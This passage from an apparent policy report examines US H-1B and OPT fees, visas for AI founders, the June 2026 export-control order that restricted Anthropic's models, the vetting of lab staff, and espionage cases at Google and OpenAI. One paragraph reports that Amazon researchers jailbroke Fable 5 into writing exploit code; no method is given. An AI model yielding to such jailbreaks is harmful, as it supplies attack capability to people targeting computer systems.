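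The government asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, for a stay, which would have let USCIS go on charging the fee during the appeal. The court refused on 24 July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the government had not shown it was likely to prove its authority to impose the fee. The refusal left the June decision in force during the appeal, but the court could still rule for the government when it decides the appeal. Brown University (2026) and Mehta are therefore imprecise when they say the court "upheld" the decision.

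On 18 September, Trump extended the proclamation to 21 September 2027. At the end of that month, a second federal judge, in California, blocked the fee, including under the extension, because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking procedure. The government appealed that decision too. In October, USCIS began to approve some petitions filed without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026). Envoy Global's *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), updated in November, confirms that the agency was still not collecting the fee. According to National Law Review (2026), USCIS has said it will resume collecting the fee if it wins on appeal, so a company that plans to recruit from abroad next year does not know what each hire will cost.

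### Two further fees, still only proposed

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a charge under different legal authority. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to the fees for every petition that counts towards the cap. DHS divided $8.78 billion in annual immigration costs, including immigration courts and border inspections, by 85,000 petitions and rounded to the nearest $5, according to RN Law Group's *DHS Proposes a $103,265 Fee on Every H-1B Cap Petition*. A typical employer's total government fees would rise from $3,595 to $106,860, according to the Institute for Progress.

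Unlike the 2025 payment, this fee would apply to students who move from OPT to an H-1B inside the country (National Law Review, 2026), and it would exempt universities. A company would not pay it to hire someone who already holds an H-1B under the cap, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). A founding team could therefore recruit such people from Google or OpenAI without paying the fee, but it would usually owe the full amount for a postdoctoral researcher whom a university had hired outside the cap.

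The other proposal, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), would charge a university $70,000 before a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 before each later one. The university could pass the cost on to the student or the employer, as National Law Review (2026) notes. If DHS adopted both proposals unchanged, the new charges for a STEM graduate who used all three years of OPT and then moved to a company on an H-1B would total $203,265.

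| Charge | What triggers it | Student who moves to an H-1B inside the US | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 payment, September 2025 | New H-1B petition for someone abroad | Usually exempt | Not collected; government appeals pending |
| $103,265 fee, proposed August 2026 | New H-1B petition under the cap | Employer pays | Proposal; comments closed 24 September |
| $70,000 and $30,000 fees, proposed October 2026 | First and later periods of OPT | University pays at the OPT stage | Proposal; main comment period closed 9 November |

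Pabian Law (2026) still described the $103,265 fee as a proposal in a 13 November update. According to Duane Morris' *Homeland Security Proposes $70,000 And $30,000 Fees For F-1 Optional Practical Training* (2026), the OPT fees would start 60 days after DHS issued a final rule, and students with an earlier approval or recommendation could finish the OPT period it covered without paying. Duane Morris expects lawsuits.

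Opponents have already made some of the arguments that such lawsuits would use. *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026), written for the Chamber of Commerce, argues that the law lets DHS recover only the cost of providing immigration services, and that DHS took the amount of the OPT fee from the H-1B fee instead of calculating the cost of running OPT. The Institute for Progress objects to the $103,265 fee on similar grounds, since about 64 per cent of the money would go to agencies other than USCIS. Even if the courts accept these arguments, employers and students have to make plans before the courts rule.

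### How employers responded to the 2025 payment

DHS published the most direct evidence of the fee's effect in the appendix to its H-1B proposal. New petitions for workers outside the country fell by 91.2 per cent after the fee took effect, as the Institute for Progress reports. The year-on-year fall was 81 per cent in the first full month and more than 97 per cent in the last. DHS calls this a short-term shock, and some employers were probably waiting, because the proclamation was due to expire after a year and a court might end it sooner. But the decline grew over time, when it should have eased if employers had only needed time to adjust.

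That figure describes only workers abroad, and some of the employers probably hired people already in the United States instead. A broader measure, the number of candidates employers register for the lottery each spring, fell 38 per cent, from 343,981 for the 2026 fiscal year to 211,600 for 2027. Munis links the fall to the fee, but a change to the lottery also contributed. From 27 February 2026, DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B* (2025) replaced an equal draw with one that favours higher pay. Each candidate now gets between one and four entries, depending on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. Employers therefore had less reason to register junior, low-paid candidates, whether or not they would have owed the fee. Both policies first applied to the same lottery, so the total is not enough to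 separate their effects.

Outsourcing companies cut back most sharply. Registrations by the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms fell from 24,946 to 2,055, according to White House figures reported by National Law Review. If those figures cover the same two lotteries, these firms account for about a sixth of the total decline. Fewer registrations from them improve other candidates' chances of selection. In the 2026 fiscal year, USCIS needed to select about 120,000 registrations to fill 85,000 places, because some selections never become approved petitions, and the average candidate had about a 35 per cent chance. If USCIS selected the same number from 211,600 registrations, the average chance would be 57 per cent, and higher for a researcher whose salary level qualifies for four entries. The 2025 changes may therefore have made the H-1B easier to get for frontier labs that recruit mainly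 from US universities.

Munis compared employers' certified H-1B applications in the first quarter of 2026 with those a year earlier. OpenAI's more than tripled, Anthropic's rose from roughly 10 to nearly 60, and Nvidia's rose by 19 per cent to about 765. Amazon, Google and Microsoft recorded steep declines, and Meta and Apple smaller ones. The data do not show whether OpenAI or Nvidia paid the fee, although the headline says they are "paying up". An employer obtains certification from the Department of Labor, which checks the promised wage and working conditions, before it sends USCIS a petition. The counts also include existing staff who were promoted and people who transferred from other employers, for whom the fee was rarely due. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly anyway, but the figures do show that the fee did not lead either lab to give up on the visa.

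### The dispute over wages and abuse

Supporters of higher fees argue that employers use the H-1B to hire foreigners for less than they would pay Americans. George Borjas, an economist whose work DHS relies on, estimated in 2026 that H-1B workers earn 16 per cent less than similar Americans. If he is right, a large fee offsets some of what the employer saves. In a job that would pay an American $120,000, a 16 per cent saving is $19,200 a year, or about $115,000 over the six years of a visa, so an employer could pay the $100,000 fee and still save about $15,000. A 5 per cent saving would total only $36,000 over the same period.

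Other economists dispute the 16 per cent wage gap. Adam Ozimek and Jiaxin He corrected what they considered errors in Borjas's paper and found a gap of 5 per cent. Michael Clemens made further corrections and found that H-1B workers earn 6 per cent more than comparable Americans. The Institute for Progress put each estimate into Borjas's simulation of employers' demand. With his own wage gap, a $100,000 fee cuts demand by 63 per cent but still leaves just enough petitions to fill the cap. With the 5 per cent gap, approved visas under the cap fall by 13 per cent, and with Clemens's premium they fall by 38 per cent. The think tank also surveyed regular H-1B sponsors, whose median answer implied a fall of 36 per cent.

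The think tank that produced several of these forecasts opposes the fee, and sponsors surveyed about a charge they dislike have a reason to exaggerate. The forecasts also start from the 343,981 registrations of the 2026 fiscal year, a level from which demand could fall by 65 per cent before any place went unused. Starting from 211,600, a further fall of about 43 per cent would be enough to reach that point, if the same share of selections led to visas. DHS assumes that employers will fill all 85,000 places whatever the fee, which is the least plausible forecast given what happened to petitions for workers abroad.

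The argument about abuse has more support, at least for outsourcing. Firms that entered many candidates for routine IT jobs took lottery places that could have gone to researchers. The Institute for Progress itself accepts that a higher price could direct visas to the workers employers value most. It proposes that USCIS start at $103,265 and lower the price until employers commit to enough petitions to fill the cap. This would favour large labs over start-ups, because large labs can bid more for the same person.

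DHS wants the OPT fee to deter fraud, such as false worksites and "pay-to-stay" arrangements, in which a graduate effectively buys the right to remain. The Center for Immigration Studies' *DHS Proposes Regulatory Changes to Reform the Student, Exchange Visitor, and Foreign* calls for ending OPT after graduation altogether. Critics of the programme also object that many students on OPT, and their employers, pay no Social Security or Medicare tax, which makes the students cheaper to hire than Americans. Shen accepts that the fraud is serious, but replies that a flat fee would fall almost entirely on honest students and that none of the revenue would fund better enforcement. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that colleges told DHS they could not afford the fee and that passing it to students would create a "pay-to-play" system.

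Little of this dispute concerns frontier labs. They pay AI researchers far more than most H-1B employers pay their staff, so the wage argument is not a strong reason for a government to tax their hiring. The proclamation lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, as National Law Review notes. If the fee returns, exempting the AI industry would help every developer, while exempting one company would give it an advantage over rivals that still had to pay.

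### What the fee costs a large lab and a small one

The $100,000 fee can take a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of a large lab's. A lab with $1 billion to spend that hires 50 researchers from abroad would pay $5 million in fees, or 0.5 per cent of its budget. A start-up with $5 million that hires ten would pay $1 million, or 20 per cent of its budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chamber of Commerce warned as soon as the fee was introduced that it would make H-1B hiring especially difficult for smaller businesses.

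Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman spoke well of the policy in 2025. Altman told an interviewer that aligning financial incentives this way "seems good" to him. The fee may help their companies because they can afford it and a small competitor cannot, although neither man gave that as a reason. Huang, who immigrated as a child, acknowledged that his family could not have afforded $100,000.

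The start-up in this example is too small to train a frontier model, though. Anthropic's first announced round was $124 million, and ten fees would have taken less than 1 per cent of it. Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop each had a first round of at least $1 billion, of which ten fees would have taken at most 0.1 per cent. Once investors are ready to back a frontier lab, a visa fee is unlikely to stop it from opening. The fee is more likely to prevent a lab earlier, if it keeps a future founder from getting a first job in the United States or leads a student to choose another country.

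The OPT proposal is the most important of the three in this respect, because CSET estimates that 72 per cent of the immigrant founders in its sample first came on student visas. Students consider the whole path from study to work before they enrol. If a university will not pay $70,000 for OPT and the student cannot, the student will be unable to stay and work after graduation unless an employer can secure another visa in time. A lab may pay for the most promising students, but universities and employers cannot easily tell which 23-year-old will be able to lead a training run at 32, and the fee would be due long before they could know.

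### Visas for founders

Foreign researchers who want to start a company have several options, though none was designed for founders. OPT is the simplest for recent graduates, who can spend the first 12 months working for their own business in the field they studied. The STEM extension requires an employer to sign a training plan and supervise the work, which founders cannot do for themselves. A student who founds a company on OPT therefore needs another visa or a genuine supervisor within about a year.

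An engineer at Google who holds an H-1B can own shares in a new company but can't work there until the company files its own petition. Since January 2025, USCIS rules have explicitly allowed a company to sponsor its majority owner, if the owner spends most of their time on specialist work rather than running the business. The first two approvals last 18 months each, half the usual term. The company must also pay the going wage for the job, so the owner can't go without a salary until investors arrive, as founders commonly do. Someone who resigns before the new petition is ready normally has up to 60 days to find another legal basis to stay.

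That wage may soon rise. A Department of Labor rule reached final review in November 2026. If the department keeps the levels it proposed in March, the rule would raise the minimum for the most junior category from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay in the occupation, and for the most senior from the 67th to the 88th. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reports that the department wants to stop employers from using foreign workers to undercut American pay. A rich lab already pays above these levels, but a start-up that offers a modest salary and a large stake would have to pay more in cash. The new lottery also disadvantages such a start-up, because shares do not count towards the number of entries.

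The O-1, the uncapped visa for people of extraordinary ability, suits established researchers better. An applicant needs a major international award or must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, work as a judge of others' research, and high pay. A widely cited author on a frontier model's papers would have a strong case. USCIS grants the visa for up to three years and can extend it repeatedly. An employer or agent must file the petition, but the employer can be a company the researcher owns. UT Southwestern's *FAQ* confirms that the 2025 fee does not apply to the O-1, and neither of the proposed fees would. Munis reports that several employers have turned to other visas to avoid the H-1B payment. The O-1 is harder to get for founders who lack a public record. Someone who spent four years on unpublished work inside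 a lab may be as capable as a famous professor but have much less evidence to give USCIS.

A green card removes these limits, and researchers have three main ways to get one. They can apply without an employer if they have extraordinary ability, judged by a standard close to that of the O-1, or if they qualify for a national interest waiver, which is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability whose work benefits the country. The third and most common route requires an employer, which usually has to show that it could not find a qualified American for the job. Founders can rarely use this route through their own companies, because officials doubt that a business would honestly advertise its owner's job.

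All three routes involve a queue. People born in any one country can normally receive at most 7 per cent of the employment-based green cards available each year, so those born in India or China can wait many years after approval, even if they hold another passport. India and China are the two most common countries of origin among the immigrant founders in the Institute for Progress's count of leading AI companies. A researcher in that queue can usually extend an H-1B beyond six years, but still depends on a sponsor during the years when many people are most likely to start a company.

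The new fees barely change the decision to leave for someone already at a frontier lab. The 2025 fee did not apply to a move to a new company from inside the country, and the proposed fee would not apply if the person had already been counted against the H-1B cap. The older rules on sponsorship, wages and green cards are a greater obstacle.

### What happened when earlier limits took effect

Companies that cannot get visas may hire the same people in another country. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, tested this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, which links H-1B records to data on the foreign operations of US multinationals. She first used the fall in the cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year. If visa restrictions push jobs abroad, companies that had relied heavily on H-1B visas should have expanded abroad more than others.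 She then used years in which a USCIS lottery randomly determined how many of a company's petitions succeeded.

Both comparisons showed that visa limits led companies to hire more people abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China. The estimates imply that a multinational added roughly 0.4 employees abroad for each visa it failed to get, and that the most international companies added about 0.9. The lottery comparison is stronger evidence because the other comparison may reflect other changes in 2004 that affected companies dependent on foreign engineers.

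A frontier lab with an office in London or Toronto could likewise employ a researcher there, and Canada has since made its own offer to H-1B holders. The lab would keep the researcher and a little of its work would move to another country, but the number of labs would not change. A start-up with one office does not have this option. Over a longer period, offshoring might help new labs to appear abroad, as Mistral did after its founders had worked for Meta and DeepMind in Paris. Glennon did not study whether the people hired abroad later founded companies.

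*Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, by Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner, compares start-ups that won different shares of their H-1B lottery entries. Because the winners were chosen by chance, later differences between the companies should reflect the visas and not better management. Start-ups with higher win rates were more likely to raise further outside funding and to go public, and they obtained more patents. A Richmond Federal Reserve study that Munis cites also found higher employment, revenue and survival among companies that won.

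Other research on the lotteries found less benefit to companies. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, by Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, compared winners and losers in the lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years. An extra H-1B had no clear effect on a company's patents and raised its total employment only a little, which suggests that the new worker largely replaced someone else. Supporters of tighter limits can fairly cite this result. But the sample covered many kinds of companies, and the average may hide a large benefit to the few that needed a rare skill. Dimmock and his colleagues studied only start-ups, so their result is a better guide to small companies that depend on a few specialists, although very few of the start-ups resembled an AI lab.

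These lotteries decided whether an existing company could hire someone, so they provide little evidence about companies that were never founded. *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups* (Roach and Skrentny, 2019) is more relevant. It followed doctoral students at US research universities into their first jobs and found that foreign students were at least as interested in start-ups as American students, but less likely to join one. Visa sponsorship is a plausible reason, since large employers have lawyers and routine procedures for it. A fee of $103,265 for each graduate would add to large employers' advantage, and more people who might have joined or founded a small AI company would probably start their careers at a large one.

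## The June 2026 US order on foreign nationals and the vetting of lab staff

Export law can limit what foreign researchers do once they have a job in the United States, while the H-1B fee affects who can take one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing the company's two newest models. The employees' visas stayed valid, but for up to 18 days they could not lawfully use models that some of them had probably helped to build.

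### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology that could also have military uses. The deemed-export rule extends them to information people share in an American office. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a briefing, a demonstration or a site visit can count as sharing. BIS's published text covers technology and source code but excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

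Suppose a chip company wants an engineer to work on a controlled manufacturing process. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed export rule does not apply if she has US citizenship, a green card or protection as a refugee, so she can start at once. If she is on an H-1B or a student visa, the company has to ask whether it would need a licence to send information about the process to her home country. If it would, it also needs a licence to share that information with her. The law firm Shipman & Goodwin notes that the company must disclose this requirement to the immigration service when it sponsors her H-1B.

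Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a foreign researcher's home country is the one where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an Indian who later becomes British counts as British, even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, every citizenship a person has ever held counts. A researcher who was born in China and became Canadian before she moved to California on a work visa is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

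A licence application for an employee includes the person's passport, visa, work permit and résumé, a letter of explanation, and a plan for controlling access to the technology, according to BIS. The bureau states in *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* that its policy is to approve an application if its rules allow the technology to go to the person's home country, it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion, and the employer accepts its conditions.

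Before June 2026 the bureau had no working rule that listed AI models as controlled technology. The Biden administration issued one for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

### From the letter of 12 June to the withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

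Three days later, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including through deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

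Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, confirmed that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". Because Anthropic could not reliably check the nationality of millions of users in real time, it switched off both models for every customer. It could be more selective with its own staff, since employers have to check their workers' right to work, and it barred its foreign employees from the models. Under the legal definition of a foreign person, an employee with a green card could have kept using the models, but a colleague on an H-1B visa could not. Researchers born in India and China wait longest for green cards, so such a rule affects them for more of their careers.

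The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that every other model the company tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration believed Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told Congress that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

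On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, that "in just two weeks, we have worked diligently" to keep America's lead in AI while "safeguarding our security". Foreign staff had therefore lost Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model, for 14 days, and they regained it before Fable 5, the public version.

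Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he confirmed that deemed exports no longer needed a licence either. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for and address security risks. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models, share information about jailbreaks and do more joint research. None of Anthropic's published commitments concerns the vetting or nationality of its employees.

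The department does not seem to have set out to exclude Anthropic's foreign staff. Amazon's report was about what outsiders could make the model do, and the order covered employees because the legal term "foreign person" includes them. Neither Anthropic nor the department has mentioned anyone who resigned over it. Eighteen days would be too short to reveal much about departures, because a researcher who wanted to leave would need longer to find a job or raise money. The episode shows that the government can cut off foreign researchers' access to a frontier model overnight without changing any visas.

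### Whether the department had the power

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A section of the EAR also lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to foreigners from every country, so the controls covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a Russian officer in Moscow. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

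It is also unclear whether someone who uses a model receives any technology. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau also treated the remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power. The Miami Herald reports similar doubts among export-control experts.

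The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough use of a model can reproduce its abilities, letting people use it does transfer something. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

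These objections apply more strongly to customers than to researchers. An engineer who can open the model's weights has the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that such access is probably a release. A colleague who only types questions into the model is more like a customer. A court could therefore reject the June order as it applies to customers and still let the department require licences for foreigners who train models, the people who are also most likely to found a lab.

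The courts may never rule on the order itself. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. In July Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global, he also warned that the bureau could restrict a company's models if it did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. So a lab that employs foreign researchers has reason to prepare for another letter.

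### Four ways to vet lab staff

Governments and labs that worry about espionage can use ordinary hiring checks, stricter checks for people with more sensitive access, individual licences, or a ban based on nationality. The table shows how each would apply to two researchers who were born in China and do the same job.

| Approach | Chinese citizen on an H-1B | Chinese citizen with a green card | Main weakness |
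|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiring checks | Same check as any recruit | Same check as any recruit | Finds little about contacts with a foreign state, especially later ones |
| Checks graded by access | Deeper check for a sensitive role | Deeper check for a sensitive role | The employer may be unable to get the information it needs |
| Individual export licences | Needs a licence for controlled work | Needs no licence | Slow, and misses permanent residents and citizens |
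| Bar by nationality | Excluded | Excluded only if the bar goes beyond the export-law definition | Excludes many people who pose no risk, and misses spies of other nationalities |

Just Security argues for graded checks as part of a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements in them: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

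An AI lab would have to adapt the part on information security. A conventional company can record who opened a controlled file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, for example when a tester asks about chemical weapons. Just Security therefore suggests that labs record what employees ask their internal models and how the models respond. Labs would then have a permanent record of questions that researchers lawfully asked out of curiosity, which might make some people reluctant to work there.

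Under the proposal, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also be asked about "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. That test comes from an ITAR provision on the staff of foreign companies that receive US defence technology, and it does not treat nationality alone as grounds for refusing access. The few employees who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would undergo continuous checks modelled on those for government security clearances, which consider foreign influence and money problems.

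A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters to grade checks by access. Suppose a lab has 1,000 foreign employees, one of whom is a spy, and a deep check catches a spy half the time but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. If the lab checked them all, it would have an even chance of finding the spy and would flag about 20 innocent people. If it checked only the 50 who could copy the weights, it would wrongly flag about one. But it would miss a spy who worked elsewhere in the company, so it would still need locked rooms and activity logs.

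A private company can do little to find out whether a recruit has ties to a foreign intelligence service. About a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The partnerships can include help with vetting personnel. The memorandum would therefore help foreign employees keep their access, whereas the June order cut it off.

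**California's limits on background reports.** Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. The employer must explain the inquiry in writing, get the person's written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not show candidates their counterintelligence assessments.

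Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress exempt certain AI jobs from the state's procedures. Either change would make vetting easier but remove a protection against mistakes. If the government confused a researcher with someone of the same name, the researcher could lose access to the models and never learn why.

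### Chinese nationals and proposals to exclude them

Chinese citizens face the strictest treatment under both sets of rules. The EAR include exceptions that let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security notes that no such exception covers China. A lab would need a licence for each Chinese employee who did controlled work, and would have to keep that person away from the work while BIS reviewed the application. Under the ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

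Labs cannot always predict which rules will apply to a model's answer, because it might contain information about a civilian chemical process or about a weapon. Just Security expects that labs would have to keep some Chinese employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, and recommends that labs not restrict these employees' other access to models. Excluding them from the tests would still harm safety. Graduates of Chinese universities make up about a third of the top AI authors at US institutions, and a lab that could not assign some of them to this work would have fewer people to test its models for the most dangerous abilities.

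The Information, a technology publication, reported that administration officials had suggested going further by barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but that industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June. The letter to Anthropic ten days later revived fears of such a ban, according to Just Security.

Congress first raised the question about the national laboratories, the Department of Energy's research centres, some of which design nuclear weapons. A 2025 bill from Senator Tom Cotton would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories without a waiver. Senators wrote about the Chinese nationals there in January 2026, and a later Senate letter went to AI companies. The national laboratories are an imperfect model for those companies because the government owns most of the laboratories and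 already separates their classified work from their open research, whereas the same small team at a private lab may write publishable papers and handle model weights.

A bar would also have to define whom it excludes. The export-law definition would not cover permanent residents. A definition based on citizenship or birthplace would conflict with employment law, which generally forbids employers from rejecting permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

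### The charge against an OpenAI engineer

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that cameras filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, where he was not authorised to attend meetings. Prosecutors also allege that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag on 5 October.

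In a later filing, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes the WhatsApp messages they cite, in which this person told Alfozan that Saudi Arabia was launching an AI initiative and urged him to join. "Saudi needs you more", one message began. Prosecutors say that Alfozan agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. He had received a share grant worth $2.2 million when he joined in July 2025. The FBI arrested him three days before a one-way flight to Riyadh with his wife and baby, at the start of a planned two-month parental leave.

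The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* describes a filing dated 23 November in which prosecutors claimed that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September. They wrote that many of these included "discussions of what may be trade secrets" and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to the newspaper. His lawyer replied in court that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had cooperated with investigators, even giving them access to his phone.

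In court, the case looked less like espionage than it had in the first announcements. The week before the hearing on 24 November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, but they had not charged him with stealing it. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

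Alfozan has held a green card since 2020, so if OpenAI had received a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic, it would not have applied to him, and he would not have needed a deemed-export licence for any model. The prosecutors' account, if accurate, is a stronger argument for controlling who can enter executive meeting rooms than for screening people by immigration status. Checks on his foreign contacts might have found the messages, but only if he had disclosed them or someone had been able to read his phone.

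### Would vetting stop secrets from creating new labs?

Supporters of vetting argue that it protects more than a single company's profits, because a state or start-up abroad could use methods stolen by a spy to build a competing lab that would otherwise not exist. The best documented case is Linwei Ding's, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese AI start-ups, one of which he had founded. A document about his company's services cited his experience with Google's supercomputers and included the line "We just need to replicate and upgrade it."

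Ding's case supports the claim that a thief may want to found a company, but gives less support to the claim that theft creates frontier labs. The files described the software and hardware of Google's data centres. They would help someone run a large cluster of chips, but would not teach them how to train a model on it. His start-up is not known to have produced a competitive model. A lab that already has experienced researchers, chips and money could use such files much better, so espionage probably speeds up existing rivals more often than it adds new ones.

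A country with plenty of money and chips but few people who have trained a large model could be an exception. Saudi Arabia may be such a country. There, one recruit who brought experience and recordings of a leading lab's plans might save a new team months, though he would still need colleagues to do the rest of the work.

Vetting Ding when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have achieved little, because prosecutors dated the thefts to about three years later. Later checks might have done more. Ding travelled to China for business meetings and pitched his company to investors at a conference there, and the graded scheme would ask staff in sensitive jobs about both. Google might also have noticed sooner that a colleague was scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

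### Would exclusion send founders to rivals?

Opponents of exclusion argue that it would drive out the people it is meant to control. Just Security warns that labs that stop hiring foreigners would push them towards foreign competitors, and China is the main alternative. History gives this some support, but recent evidence on AI researchers suggests that moderate pressure does not cause mass departures. Of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at US institutions after six years that included visa problems and espionage prosecutions.

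A bar on frontier models would be harsher than anything those 87 went through, because they could still do their work. A researcher barred from using the newest model has little reason to stay at the lab that makes it. Some would move to American universities or to companies that do less sensitive work, and others to labs in London, Toronto or Beijing. One capable founding team among them would be enough to add a lab, and a founder might recruit the rest of that team from the same list of excluded colleagues.

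A sudden bar would help rivals most in its first years, because foreign researchers who have already trained frontier models would take their tacit knowledge with them. Those who arrived later would never gain that experience in the United States, so they would have less to take home. A government that wanted to limit the spread of know-how would therefore do better to restrict future recruits and let existing foreign staff keep their access. The June order instead applied immediately to all existing foreign staff.

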